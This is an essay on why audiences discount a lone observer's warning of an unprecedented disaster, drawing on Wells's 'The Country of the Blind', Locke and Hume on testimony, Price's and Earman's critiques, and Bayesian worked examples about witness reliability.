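# Why people dismiss a lone warning of a disaster that has not yet happened

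## One observer, a future disaster and an audience that cannot check

A warning is a statement that harm will or may come, made so that the hearers will act to avoid it. Usually the hearers can check for themselves or have experience of similar dangers. The case is much harder when a lone observer warns of a kind of disaster the audience has never met, on evidence it cannot examine. People have foretold a great many disasters that never came, and they have also ignored warnings of some that did. Philosophers treat the problem as part of the epistemology of testimony, the study of when one person's word gives another good reason to believe something. Probability theory offers a way to calculate how far a warning should change an opinion, and psychologists have studied how people actually respond.

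H. G. Wells dramatized this problem in 1939, when he rewrote the ending of his short story "The Country of the Blind". Its hero, a mountaineer named Nuñez, falls into a closed valley in the Andes where the whole population has been blind for fourteen generations. The villagers have no word for sight, and when he talks about it they think his mind is not fully formed. In the new ending, Nuñez sees from a distance that a rock slide is about to come down and tries to warn the villagers, who scoff at this as they have scoffed at everything else he says he sees. The slide comes, and he escapes with Medina-saroté, the woman he loves.

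The original 1904 version, reproduced in Standard Ebooks' *The Country of the Blind*, contains no such warning. In that version, the elders will let Nuñez marry only if their surgeons first remove his eyes. On what should be his last day of sight, he walks out of the village and climbs the mountain. At nightfall he is lying high on it, smiling, under the stars. The literary scholar Peñalba García (2015), in *My World Is Sight*, interprets this as Nuñez's death scene, though Wells does not explicitly say that he dies.

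### What makes the case hard

Five things about the 1939 scene make trouble for the villagers, and removing them one at a time shows how much each contributes.

First, the slide has not happened yet. If Nuñez had reported that rocks came down last night at the far end of the valley, somebody could have walked over and seen the rubble. Nobody can check a prediction that way until the event happens, and for this slide, confirmation would come too late to be useful.

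No living villager has experienced a slide of this sort either. If part of the cliff fell every twenty years, the old people would remember the last time, and the villagers would disagree only about whether it would fall this year. They believe that a smooth roof of rock covers the world and that avalanches fall from it, so they accept that heavy things can come down from above. But they have no concept of a collapsing mountainside, because they believe there are no mountains. A great landslip sealed off their valley fourteen generations ago, but the stories of that time have faded, and the valley's own thinkers have dismissed them as idle fancies. An event can therefore be unprecedented for an audience either because nothing like it has ever happened or because nobody kept a record of it.

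The villagers also cannot check the evidence, because they are blind and it is a visible sign on a distant slope. If the same sign ran through the wall of the council chamber, they could trace it with their fingers, and their touch is so fine that they might well judge it better than Nuñez could.

He is also the only witness. If the elders separately questioned a second sighted climber and he described the same place on the same cliff, his account would be hard to dismiss unless the two men had talked beforehand.

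Finally, taking precautions means giving something up. The villagers would have to leave their houses, irrigated fields and llamas, and go out towards rocks that they regard as the end of the world. If they only had to sleep on the other side of the room to be safe, they could humour Nuñez without deciding whether to believe him.

Most everyday warnings have two or three of these features and cause no difficulty. A weather forecast is about the future, and few listeners could follow the calculations behind it, but forecasters have issued thousands of forecasts and listeners remember roughly how those turned out.

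Comparing someone in Nuñez's position to Cassandra is misleading in two respects. In Greek myth, Apollo gave Cassandra, a Trojan princess, the power of prophecy, then cursed her when she refused him so that nobody would ever believe her. She foresaw the fall of Troy and could not prevent it. In the myth she is right by definition, whereas the audience of an actual warning has to work out whether it is true, so calling a person a Cassandra before the event assumes the answer. The Trojans also doubted her because of the curse, not for reasons that anyone could examine, and a Trojan who kept a tally of her past prophecies ought to have believed her. The villagers do have reasons for doubting Nuñez, which may be good or bad.

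Unlike a lone observer with good evidence, a crank is certain of a danger without adequate grounds. Most of the problem is that the audience cannot see this difference, since both speak with conviction and both may complain that nobody listens. A whistleblower, such as an engineer who leaks a falsified safety test, usually has documents that outsiders can read and colleagues who already know the facts. Whistleblowers may also be disbelieved, but their more typical problem is retaliation from people who understand exactly what they are saying.

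### Two views of why testimony justifies belief

Testimony is a person's word, when a hearer treats it as a reason to believe what the person says. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the term for any case in which one person tells another something, not only for statements in court.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book did much to revive the subject, defined testimony more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, he counts a statement as testimony only if it is evidence for what it asserts, the speaker has the competence or credentials to state it truly, and it bears on an unresolved question for people who need evidence. Critics such as Elizabeth Fricker and Jennifer Lackey replied that a hopelessly unreliable speaker still testifies, only badly. The broad definition is more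 useful for studying warnings, because the villagers cannot settle whether Nuñez is competent to report on cliffs, and under Coady's definition they would have to settle that before they could know he had testified.

David Hume argued in 1748 that experience justifies believing what other people tell us. Trust in reports comes, he wrote, from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and from having found that facts usually match what witnesses say. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, the hearer reasons that this speaker, or people like this speaker, have generally been reliable about things of this kind, so the speaker is probably reliable now and the statement is probably true. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. In its modern form, the hearer must have positive reasons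 to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony themselves. The hearer must also have no undefeated "defeater", meaning a standing reason to think the statement false or unlikely.

Reductionists disagree about what the positive reasons should concern. Global reductionists want grounds for thinking that people in general speak the truth. Coady objected that nobody has such grounds, because checking one person's reports mostly means relying on another's, and no one has time to verify personally even a fair sample of what they have heard about history or medicine. Fricker objected that testimony is too mixed a category to have a single degree of reliability, since the same friends may be excellent on their own taste in music and poor on politics. Local reductionists, including Fricker, instead want grounds to trust a particular speaker on a particular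 subject and occasion. This requirement is easier to satisfy, but it seems to imply that small children are not justified in trusting their parents, because they have not lived long enough to check them. It also has trouble explaining why a traveller can reasonably believe a stranger's directions to a hotel.

The opposing view goes back to Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary. Reid argued in 1764 that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in childhood. He concluded that nature gives people two matching dispositions. One is to speak truth, which he thought powerful even in great liars: "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times." The other, which he called the principle of credulity, is to believe what others say, without limit in children and with exceptions as they learn about deceit. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid’s Principle of Credulity*,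 restates this second principle as the rule "accept others' assertions", which a person applies until something overrides it. People learn the overriding factors individually, so two hearers can respond differently to the same report. Coady also takes this side, whose members philosophers call non-reductionists. They hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe a speaker and loses it only when there is a reason for doubt that has not itself been answered.

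The standard objection to a default right to trust what others say is that it permits gullibility. Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, that describes tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to trust the notebook and no particular reason to doubt it, and Lackey thinks believing it would be irrational. Some defenders of default trust do not share her intuition.

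Hume's argument breaks down for a lone warning because it requires the hearer to recall how reliable similar speakers have been on similar matters. The villagers have known no sighted person other than Nuñez and no other collapsing mountainside. They could fall back on the reliability of people in general, but that record comes from reports about llamas and neighbours, so Fricker's point about mixed categories applies fully. On a reductionist view, the villagers therefore have no justification for believing the warning, but that does not justify believing it false. The cliff may still fall, and a person can act on that possibility.

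Under Reid's view, which seems more favourable to Nuñez, the villagers should believe him unless they have reason to doubt him, and they have many reasons. His attempts to prove that he can see have failed. He has struck a man with a spade and run away. When he was cold and starving, he told them that the word "see" means "less than nothing". Their doctor has examined him and concluded that his eyes, which are swollen compared with the villagers' own, keep his brain in constant irritation. Reid's principle of veracity does little to help Nuñez either, because it concerns sincerity, and the villagers think he is ill rather than lying about the sky.

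In the hard case, the two views are closer than they first appear. Some defenders of default trust, such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that a hearer must stay alert for defeaters, or reasons to doubt what they are told. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether their remaining disagreement with Fricker is much more than verbal. People still disagree about which considerations count as defeaters, and in particular whether "nothing like that has ever happened" is one.

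Some philosophers hold that a hearer's belief is justified partly by the speaker's actual reliability, whether or not the hearer can detect it. David Barnett objects with an example in which two informants report on the traffic on two different roads. One is reliable and the other is not, but the driver has no reason to prefer either. Barnett argues that it seems odd to say the driver may believe one and not the other. If he is right, an audience with the same information about a lone observer and a crank ought to treat them alike. It would then reason equally well in dismissing both, even though dismissing the observer ends in disaster.

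### Four ways a warning fails

A warning can fail because the audience does not understand it. When Nuñez first arrives, for example, he says that he can see, and a villager answers that there is no such word. The villagers cannot disbelieve a claim they do not understand, and repeating it more loudly does not help.

People can also hear a warning without distortion, have good enough grounds to believe it, and still not believe it. This can happen even when they like the speaker. Medina-saroté listens with delight to Nuñez's descriptions of the stars and the mountains, but regards them as poetry. He mistakes her pleasure for understanding, an easy mistake for a lone observer with one sympathetic listener.

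Sometimes people believe a warning but do nothing, and more evidence of the danger would not change that. A villager might accept that the cliff will fall but still stay because his neighbours are staying, because he cannot move the llamas before dark, or because he expects the elders to give the order.

In the remaining case, the audience reasonably rejects the warning, given what it could know at the time. Such a warning is often false, but it may be true if the evidence that reached the audience was too weak to support it. If the disaster then happens, this reasonable rejection looks the same from the outside as an unreasonable refusal to believe. Telling the two apart requires some account of how much belief the warning deserved.

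### Bayes' rule in odds form

The usual account comes from probability theory, in a rule that bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of one in ten is odds of 1 to 9. Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "this person warns of it". Then

P(D given W) / P(not-D given W) = [P(D) / P(not-D)] × [P(W given D) / P(W given not-D)]

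The left-hand side is the odds of danger after hearing the warning. The first bracket on the right is the odds before the warning, which come from the prior, the probability the hearer already gave to the danger. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio. It is the speaker's hit rate, the probability that this person warns if the danger is real, divided by the false-alarm rate, the probability that the same person warns if there is no danger. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives P(D given W) = P(D) × P(W given D) / P(W) and a matching expression for not-D. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels P(W).

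Suppose a commuter's train is cancelled on one morning in ten, so the prior odds of a cancellation are 1 to 9. Her flatmate checks the timetable and announces a cancellation on 90 per cent of the mornings when there is one. He also misreads the screen and announces one on 5 per cent of the mornings when there is not. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, so when he announces a cancellation, the commuter should think it about 67 per cent likely that her train is off. If they move to a line that cancels one train in a thousand, and he is just as accurate, the prior odds are 1 to 999. After his announcement they are 18 to 999, and the probability of a cancellation is still under 2 per cent.

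In these terms, Hume and Reid disagree about how a hearer should set the likelihood ratio. A reductionist, following Hume, holds that the hearer must base it on the record of the speaker or of similar speakers, and several philosophers have used Bayesian reasoning to show how a hearer might do so. A follower of Reid lets the hearer start with a ratio well above one and lower it as reasons for doubt arise.

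The villagers dismiss Nuñez because their doctor believes that diseased eyes make him talk of things that are not there. If the doctor were right, Nuñez would be as likely to warn of a falling mountain when nothing is wrong as when the rock is about to go. His hit rate would equal his false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio would be one, and his warning would leave the odds unchanged. The arithmetic is correct, but the diagnosis is wrong, even though the villagers reached it by reasoning carefully from everything they had ever touched or heard.

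## Testimony against everything the audience has experienced

More than two centuries before Wells wrote his story, John Locke described a hearer much like the blind villagers, a sensible man whose whole experience counted against a true report. In *Of Probability*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), a Dutch ambassador describes Holland to the curious king of Siam. He says that in cold weather the water there sometimes becomes so hard that men walk on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king answers that he had believed the ambassador's earlier strange stories because he took him for a sober, fair man, "but now I am sure you lie."

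Locke thought that a belief short of certainty can rest on its fit with the hearer's own experience and on other people's testimony. An Englishman who hears that somebody walked across a frozen pond in midwinter has both. A person born in the tropics has only the testimony, so whether he believes it depends on how many witnesses there are, how honest and skilled they are, and whether they have any interest in lying. Locke wrote that if all his experience contradicts the report, even a witness of spotless character will hardly persuade him.

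Locke is describing how people behave, and he does not say whether the king was right. The king could not keep both his belief about water and his trust in the ambassador, so he gave up his trust in the ambassador. The villagers treat Nuñez the same way, becoming surer that he is ill with each thing he says about sight.

### Hume's argument

Hume wrote *Of Miracles* to show that testimony could never establish a miracle as the foundation of a religion. But the first half of the essay makes a four-step argument that applies to any report of something unheard-of.

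1. Trust in witnesses rests on experience, as reductionists hold.
2. Uniform experience, meaning a record of observations with no exception in it, is also evidence, and it counts against any event that would break the pattern.
3. A hearer who receives a report of such an event therefore has experience on both sides, and must weigh one against the other.
4. So the more unusual the event, the stronger the testimony must be, and a report of something wholly unheard-of needs very strong testimony indeed.

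Hume described weighing evidence as subtracting the observations on one side from those on the other. A hundred observations against fifty leave a person in doubt, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. He also thought testimony weighs less when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, gain from what they say, hesitate, or insist with "too violent asseverations". A lone observer of a coming disaster is the only witness and has good reason to be vehement, so his testimony has two of these weaknesses even if he is right.

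Hume concluded from this that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would weigh the probability that the speaker was lying or mistaken against the probability that it had happened, and reject whichever was the greater miracle.

Hume's contemporary George Campbell called this maxim "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant". The philosopher of science John Earman agrees in *Hume's Abject Failure*. He argues that, in terms of probability, the maxim means that testimony makes an event more likely than not only if the event is more likely than not given the testimony, which is true of any event. A hearer who follows the maxim does at least compare the chance of the event with the chance of a false report of it, but has to estimate both chances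 without its help.

### Contrary to experience, or only outside it

The king of Siam was an awkward case for Hume because the king had only ever seen water as a liquid and mistakenly disbelieved reports of ice. According to Earman, the objection was well known at the time, but the first edition of Hume's essay did not mention it. In the 1750 edition, Hume added an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume wrote that the prince "reasoned justly" and that it naturally took very strong testimony to convince him. But Hume held that the effects of frost were "not contrary to his experience", only "not conformable to it".

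Hume explained the difference in a footnote. The people of Sumatra have always seen water flow in their own climate, so a river freezing there would be contrary to their experience. They have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. An event is therefore contrary to experience if it breaks a pattern in the same circumstances in which people observed the pattern. It is merely not conformable to experience if it happens in circumstances they have never observed and resembles nothing they know. Hume added that ice is hard to anticipate even by analogy. Water turns from liquid to solid all at once rather than thickening gradually as it cools, so somebody who knew only warm and cool water would expect cold water to be liquid too.

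By this standard, the prince could reasonably ask for strong evidence, but the king should not have been sure that the ambassador was lying.

The distinction matters for warnings because a person who warns of an unprecedented event usually claims that something has changed, for example that water has got in behind the rock or a crack has opened. If so, the villagers' fourteen generations of experience come from a cliff without a crack, and they are like Sumatrans talking about Muscovy. If nothing has changed, their experience counts in full. They have only Nuñez's word for the crack, so how much their experience counts against his warning depends partly on whether he is right about it.

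Several critics, beginning with Campbell, have thought the distinction evasive. They see no reason why solid water should be less contrary to the prince's experience than a dead man's return to life. Earman argues that no two occasions are alike in every respect, so if any difference is enough to set past experience aside, experience never counts against anything. If only relevant differences are enough, the hearer must already know which ones are relevant. The prince did not, because he had yet to learn that temperature could make water solid.

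Richard Price, a dissenting minister who wrote one of the best early replies to Hume, was more sympathetic to the distinction and more critical of the king. In the dissertation that Earman reprints, Price blames the king's mistake on his failure to ask whether the circumstances were the same. Price imagines telling an ordinary man that you can bottle lightning and discharge it through your acquaintances. The man would think you were crazy or lying. A better reasoner, Price says, would remember how little of nature he had observed and ask how good the testimony was. Price also wanted hearers to stay on guard against deception.

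An event that a person has never experienced may still resemble one they have. Earman points out that the prince must have seen steam turn to water and molten metal harden as they cooled, so he should have given ice some small probability before any traveller mentioned it. Langtry, in *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous*, adds that such a prince could have had theoretical evidence for freezing without seeing it or hearing a reliable report of it. The villagers, too, already accept that avalanches fall from above. But Earman also warns that analogies can be stretched. Anyone who finds a precedent for ice in cooling metal can find one for resurrection in people who wake from a catatonic state, and a crank can offer analogies too.

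### Price's newspaper

Price's main objection was to weighing an event's improbability against the chance of a false report. Suppose a newspaper is right only two times in three, and it prints the winning number in a large lottery. Before the draw, the odds against that number were thousands to one, far longer than the odds against a misprint. If a hearer should reject any event that is less probable than a false report, the reader should reject this result and every other lottery result the paper prints. Price thought this plainly absurd, because the reader would have to treat a paper that is right six times in nine as if it were not right even once in nine.

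The odds form of Bayes' rule explains why the reader is right. Suppose the lottery has 1,000 tickets and the paper reports that number 79 won. The prior odds that 79 won are 1 to 999. If 79 did win, the paper prints 79 with probability 2/3. If another number won, the paper prints a wrong number with probability 1/3, and if it is equally likely to print any of the 999 wrong numbers, the probability that it prints 79 is 1/3 divided by 999. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 × 999, or 1,998, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives 2 to 1. The answer is the same with a million tickets, because the size of the lottery cancels out.

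Price concluded that improbability alone never weakens the word of an honest witness. Earman, following the mathematician Laplace, gives a counterexample. An urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten says that it is white. The likelihood ratio is only 9, and the probability that the ball is white is 1 in 112. Every mistake about a black ball produces the same false report, "white", whereas the newspaper's mistakes in the lottery are spread over hundreds of wrong numbers, so a false report of 79 is rare.

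Warnings are usually more like the urn. If the cliff is going to hold and Nuñez misjudges it, he can make only one mistake, which is to say it will fall. Naming the hour does not help him much, because a mistaken man could have named any hour. The improbability of that particular hour cancels, as it did for the lottery number, but the improbability that the cliff will fall at all remains. Earman thinks there is no general answer for extraordinary reports, since much depends on what else the witness might have seen and said. A report of a man walking on a lake is like the urn if the only alternative is an empty lake, but more like the lottery if there are many alternatives that would each look different, such as a man hanging from a balloon by fine wires.

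The result of 1 in 112 also depends on a rather poor witness. Langtry imagines a pack with one ace of spades and fifty-one queens of hearts, and says that a person may still be justified in believing a normally reliable witness who reports the ace. This is plausible because people rarely mistake a red queen for a black ace. If they did so once in every thousand times they saw a queen, the report would make the ace about 95 per cent probable. Hume quoted a Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", and Earman distinguishes two things it could mean. The first is that, for any witness who sometimes errs, some story is too improbable to accept on that witness's word alone. This is true, but it does not imply the second, which is that some story is so improbable that no possible witness could make it credible.

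Price did accept that an improbable story can make people suspect the speaker's motives. Suppose some friends have bet that a particular number will be drawn first, and a man comes in and reports that number. They will doubt him if he knew about the bet, but they will believe him if he is a stranger who had never heard of it, since only the draw could have led him to that number. An audience can judge a warning the same way. A passing geologist who has no quarrel with anyone in the valley is in the stranger's position, whereas a man who has been trying for months to get the villagers to move has another reason to say that the cliff is unsafe.

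### A probability of zero

Earman's most serious charge is that the second step of Hume's argument relies on a faulty rule of induction. Under the rule he attributes to Hume, once people have examined enough cases of a thing and found them all alike, the probability that every case is alike is 1. An exception then has a probability of 0. In the odds form, its prior odds are also 0, and they stay at 0 however large the likelihood ratio is. A person who followed this rule could never discover an exception from testimony or any other evidence.

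Scientists do not reason this way. Earman notes that physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and never verified that one decayed, yet they spend time and money on experiments to find out whether protons decay. The experiments would make no sense if physicists gave decay a probability of zero. Langtry observes that when an astronomical observation conflicts with a theory, astronomers may accept it as grounds for abandoning the theory even though nobody repeats the observation for decades, rather than reply that the observer must be deluded because so much experience supports the theory.

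Hume may not have held so extreme a view. He wrote of setting "proof against proof", with the stronger one prevailing, which makes little sense if one side already has zero probability. But when he discussed the many well-attested cures at the tomb of a French abbé, he thought "the absolute impossibility" of such events a sufficient answer to all the witnesses. Earman replies that Hume cannot hold both positions. If uniform experience leaves even a tiny probability of an exception, good enough testimony can in principle outweigh that experience, and a marvel differs from a miracle only in degree. Price thought some probability does remain, since even a million throws of a solid that always lands on the same face leave the next throw uncertain. The fact that nothing like a predicted disaster has ever happened can therefore justify a low prior, perhaps a very low one, but not a refusal to listen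 to the warning.

Pooling other people's observations with his own would have shown the king of Siam that experience of water was not uniform, because others had seen ice, but pooling does not help an audience facing an event that no human being has seen. A defender of Hume might say that the king's mistake was to consult only his own experience, and the footnote on Muscovy can suggest this reading. Earman makes two objections. First, if human beings first lived in the hot climate of Africa, the pooled experience of the whole species once contained no ice, and the rule would have required everyone to give a true report of it a probability of zero. Second, a person can learn what others have observed only by taking their word for it. Hume's argument weighs testimony against experience, so he cannot count other people's testimony as experience.

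### From reports of ice to warnings

Hume said that his argument against miracles applied "without any variation" to prophecies, because human beings cannot foretell the future and any genuine prophecy would therefore be a miracle. That may be a reason to reject an oracle, but it does not apply to a person who expects a cliff to fall because it has a crack in it. That person is inferring the future from past experience, as Hume thought everyone does when they expect bread to nourish them.

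Hume was also more open to reports of catastrophe than his maxim suggests. Suppose, he wrote, that writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from the first of January 1600, and that travellers reported the same tradition from every country. Philosophers ought then to accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes. He thought so many analogies pointed to the decay and dissolution of nature that testimony could establish an event tending that way, provided it was "very extensive and uniform". He would not have accepted the resurrection of Queen Elizabeth on the word of her physicians and the whole court. But a lone observer's testimony is never extensive, and the darkness in his example had already happened.

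The ambassador, unlike Nuñez, was talking about something that people had seen. The king had to consider only whether the ambassador was lying or his senses had deceived him. A lone observer who predicts a disaster can be honest and see everything correctly but still draw the wrong conclusion. When he says, "There is a crack across the cliff, and it is wider than yesterday," he is giving ordinary testimony. When he adds, "The cliff will come down tonight," he is making an inference, which may be wrong if he knows nothing about rock, however good his eyesight.

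Some philosophers would say that the second part has no solid basis. In the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a chain of testimony can convey knowledge only if it ends in a speaker who knows the thing directly, for instance by perception, and nobody has perceived tomorrow's landslide. Locke drew a similar line in a later chapter of his *Essay*, which Project Gutenberg reproduces. He wrote that matters of fact that people can observe are "capable of human testimony", but that people have only analogy for things beyond the reach of the senses, such as life on other planets or the hidden causes of magnetism. He did not list future events among these things, and he thought constant experience could make people practically certain that iron would go on sinking in water. Constant experience offers no such support for an unprecedented event.

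### Knowing what has not happened yet

A lone observer can pass on knowledge of a coming disaster only if the future can be known. Swartz (1997), in *Is knowledge of the future possible?*, argues that it can, even though something could always prevent the predicted event, because knowledge does not require that error be impossible. A person needs good grounds for the prediction, and the prediction has to be true. By that standard, people know a great deal about the future. Cariani, in *Human Foreknowledge*, gives the examples of a crystal glass dropped from the tenth floor, which will shatter, and of snow in Chicago next winter.

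This still leaves the question of how anyone gets such knowledge. The ambassador believed in ice because he had seen it, but a landslide that has not happened cannot cause anyone's belief. Cariani cites a solution by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which Anna can know that her ice cream will melt if a single cause, of the right kind, produces both her belief and the melting. Similarly, a movement deep in the rock might open the crack that Nuñez sees and later bring down the cliff. His belief would then be properly connected to the slide, although the slide did not cause it. A crank's belief has no such connection, even if his prediction happens to come true.

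A more difficult objection is that if the future is open, nothing yet settles whether the cliff will fall. Knowledge requires truth, so it seems that nobody can know what will happen. Cariani does not commit himself to an open future, but he argues that even those who believe in one can resist this conclusion. A prediction may already be either true or false although nothing yet settles which, much as a man standing on the border between Washington and Maryland is definitely in one or the other without being definitely in either. Whether the person making the prediction has knowledge may be unsettled in the same way.

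Cariani gives the example of somebody who asserts on Monday that it will snow on Tuesday. Suppose she meets every condition for knowledge except that it is not yet settled whether it will snow. On Monday it is indeterminate whether she knows. If it snows on Tuesday, it becomes settled that she knew on Monday, and that her assertion met the common standard that people should assert only what they know. Somebody who made the same assertion without adequate grounds did not know, even if it snows. In the same way, a lone observer may have known about a disaster that a crank only guessed correctly, but this does not help an audience that has to decide before the event.

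Ninan (2022) observes in *Assertion, Evidence, and the Future* that a person may be in a position to say that something will happen, and later not be in a position to say that it did, without having gained or lost any relevant evidence. For example, a man who leaves the valley in the afternoon might properly say that the cliff will fall that night, but the next morning, far away and without news, he might hesitate to say that it fell. Ninan explains this by saying that people in such cases lose knowledge simply by moving through time, which implies that they did know beforehand what would happen.

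A warning about the future can convey knowledge, but a low probability may prevent it from doing so. Cariani mentions the possibility that nobody can know something that has only a small chance of being true, and many serious warnings are about small chances. If Nuñez thinks there is a one in ten chance that the cliff will fall tonight, he does not know that it will, so the villagers cannot learn that from him. But he may well know that the slope is already unstable. The villagers could learn that from him, and it might be reason enough to sleep somewhere else.

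## How far one person's word should move belief and action

The villagers can reasonably leave without being certain that the cliff will fall. To decide, they need a rough idea of how likely a slide is given Nuñez's warning, and how likely it must be for leaving to be worth the trouble.

### The rock slide in numbers

Suppose that before Nuñez speaks, the villagers should put the probability of a rock slide this week at 1 in 1,000. When a slide is coming, he notices and warns them nine times in ten, a hit rate of 0.9. When no slide is coming, he still warns them one week in a hundred, a false-alarm rate of 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 999 by this ratio, giving 90 to 999, a probability of about 8 per cent.

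That figure is low, even though Nuñez is a good witness, because quiet weeks are far more common than dangerous ones. In 100,000 weeks there would be 100 slides, and he would warn of 90 of them. He would also give 999 false warnings in the other 99,900 weeks, so only 90 of his 1,089 warnings would be true.

A villager who thinks Nuñez half mad will expect many more false alarms. If Nuñez warns in half of all quiet weeks, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8, and his warning raises the probability of a slide from 0.1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. His hit rate matters much less. If he never missed a slide, his warning would raise the probability to 9 per cent instead of 8. For his warning alone to raise it above 50 per cent, he could give no more than about one false alarm in twenty-one years of quiet weeks.

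The answer also depends heavily on the prior, as it did with the commuter's trains. A probability of 1 in 1,000 each week means a slide about every nineteen years, which is a high estimate for a cliff that nobody alive has known to fall. If the prior were 1 in 100,000, the same warning from the same careful man would leave the probability of a slide below 0.1 per cent.

### A second witness

A second sighted climber, as good as Nuñez, then looks at the cliff for himself and gives the same warning. The two likelihood ratios multiply to 8,100, so the odds of a slide become 8,100 to 999 and its probability rises from 8 per cent to about 89 per cent.

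Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two men's warnings are independent of each other in the weeks when a slide is coming and, considered separately, in the weeks when none is. In the weeks when none is coming, for example, a false alarm from one man must not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Their warnings will still tend to coincide across all the weeks, because both men are watching the same cliff.

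People tried to calculate the force of several witnesses long before they had this rule. Earman describes an anonymous essay of 1699 in which one witness gives a hearer assurance *a* of an event, a second removes the fraction *a* of the remaining doubt, and so on, so that N witnesses give an assurance of 1 − (1 − a)^N. This formula holds only in special circumstances, and it goes badly wrong with witnesses whose word is worthless. If the probability of a slide is 1 in 1,000, such witnesses leave it there however many of them speak, but the formula would raise it to about one half after 700 of them.

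In 1838 the mathematician Charles Babbage argued against Hume that enough independent witnesses can outweigh any improbability, if each speaks the truth more often than not. Earman shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each witness is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. Twelve independent climbers who each warned in half of all quiet weeks would be poor witnesses individually, but if all twelve warned in the same week, the probability of a slide would be about 54 per cent.

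Most of this gain disappears if the witnesses share a source. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the second climber never looked and is only repeating Nuñez. If a slide is coming and Nuñez has warned of it, the second climber also warns with probability 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.91. If Nuñez has raised a false alarm, the second climber also warns with probability 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01), or 0.109. His warning then multiplies the odds of a slide by only 8.3.

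| Chance that the second man is only repeating Nuñez | His warning multiplies the odds by | Probability of a slide after both warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 89% |
| 1% | 45 | 80% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 100% | 1 | 8% |

Two men who have never spoken to each other will still raise the same false alarms if the same guide taught them both to mistake a harmless seam for a crack.

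Agreement between independent witnesses counts for most when they could have disagreed in many ways. After one report in Price's newspaper, the odds that the result is correct are 2 to 1, whether it is a lottery number or a coin toss. If a second paper of the same quality sends its own reporter and prints the same result, the odds rise to 4 to 1 for the coin toss. For a lottery with 1,000 tickets, they rise to nearly 4,000 to 1, because two papers will seldom pick the same wrong number out of 999. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann discuss this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony* (2003). Likewise, two climbers who separately point to the same ledge, out of hundreds, give stronger evidence than two who agree only that something will fall.

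The evidence is mixed on how well people allow for reports that share a source. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (*The Illusion of Consensus*, 2019) found people equally confident in a conclusion whether it came from several independent primary sources or from only one. But the one replication attempt listed in FORRT's register of replications, from 2023, failed.

### Revising trust along with the claim

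The villagers do not know Nuñez's hit rate or false-alarm rate, so they have to judge him partly by what he says. If he says something very improbable, they have some reason to trust him less. Bovens and Hartmann built a model of a hearer who revises their belief in a claim and their trust in the speaker at the same time. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compare it with a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in *Formal models of source reliability*.

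In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the speaker is either perfectly reliable or a "randomizer", who makes the claim with some fixed probability, *a*, whether or not it is true. Suppose the villagers think it 89 per cent likely that Nuñez is reliable, and think that if he is a randomizer, he gives this warning in 9.1 per cent of weeks. His hit rate is then 0.89 + (0.11 × 0.091), or 0.9, and his false-alarm rate is 0.11 × 0.091, or 0.01. These are the same rates as before, so his warning again raises the probability of a slide to about 8 per cent.

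But the warning also lowers the probability that he is reliable from 89 per cent to about 8 per cent. A reliable man would warn only when a slide was coming, in one week out of 1,000, whereas a randomizer would warn in 91 weeks. The villagers should therefore take the danger more seriously than they did and trust Nuñez much less. If a second, independent climber then gives the same warning, the probability of a slide rises to 89 per cent and the probability that Nuñez is reliable recovers to 88 per cent.

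In this model, trust in a speaker falls whenever the claim is less probable than *a*, the chance that an unreliable speaker would make it anyway. By this reasoning, the king of Siam could properly trust the ambassador less after hearing about ice, but he should still have thought ice more likely than before.

In Olsson's model, the hearer spreads belief over every level of reliability the speaker might have, from always right to always wrong. If the hearer's average estimate of that reliability is below one half, the hearer treats the speaker's word as evidence for the opposite. Villagers who thought of Nuñez this way would feel safer after his warning. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, by contrast, a useless speaker's word does not change the hearer's belief.

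Experiments suggest that people revise their opinions of both the claim and the speaker, and that an unreliable speaker can make a claim less convincing. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 99 people how convincing they found various claims, before and after learning who made them. For example, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict claimed that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by about 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. Another 131 people rated the speakers. Their ratings of a speaker's reliability fell by 1.1 points after an unexpected claim and rose by about half a point after an expected one.

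When Collins and colleagues repeated the work with new participants, trust fell by only 0.2 points after an unexpected claim, too little to distinguish from no effect. They then ran a further experiment with 416 people without asking about reliability. Participants read that a speaker had told somebody something expected or unexpected, then rated an unrelated claim from the same speaker. They found the unrelated claim 0.6 points more convincing after the expected remark than after the unexpected one.

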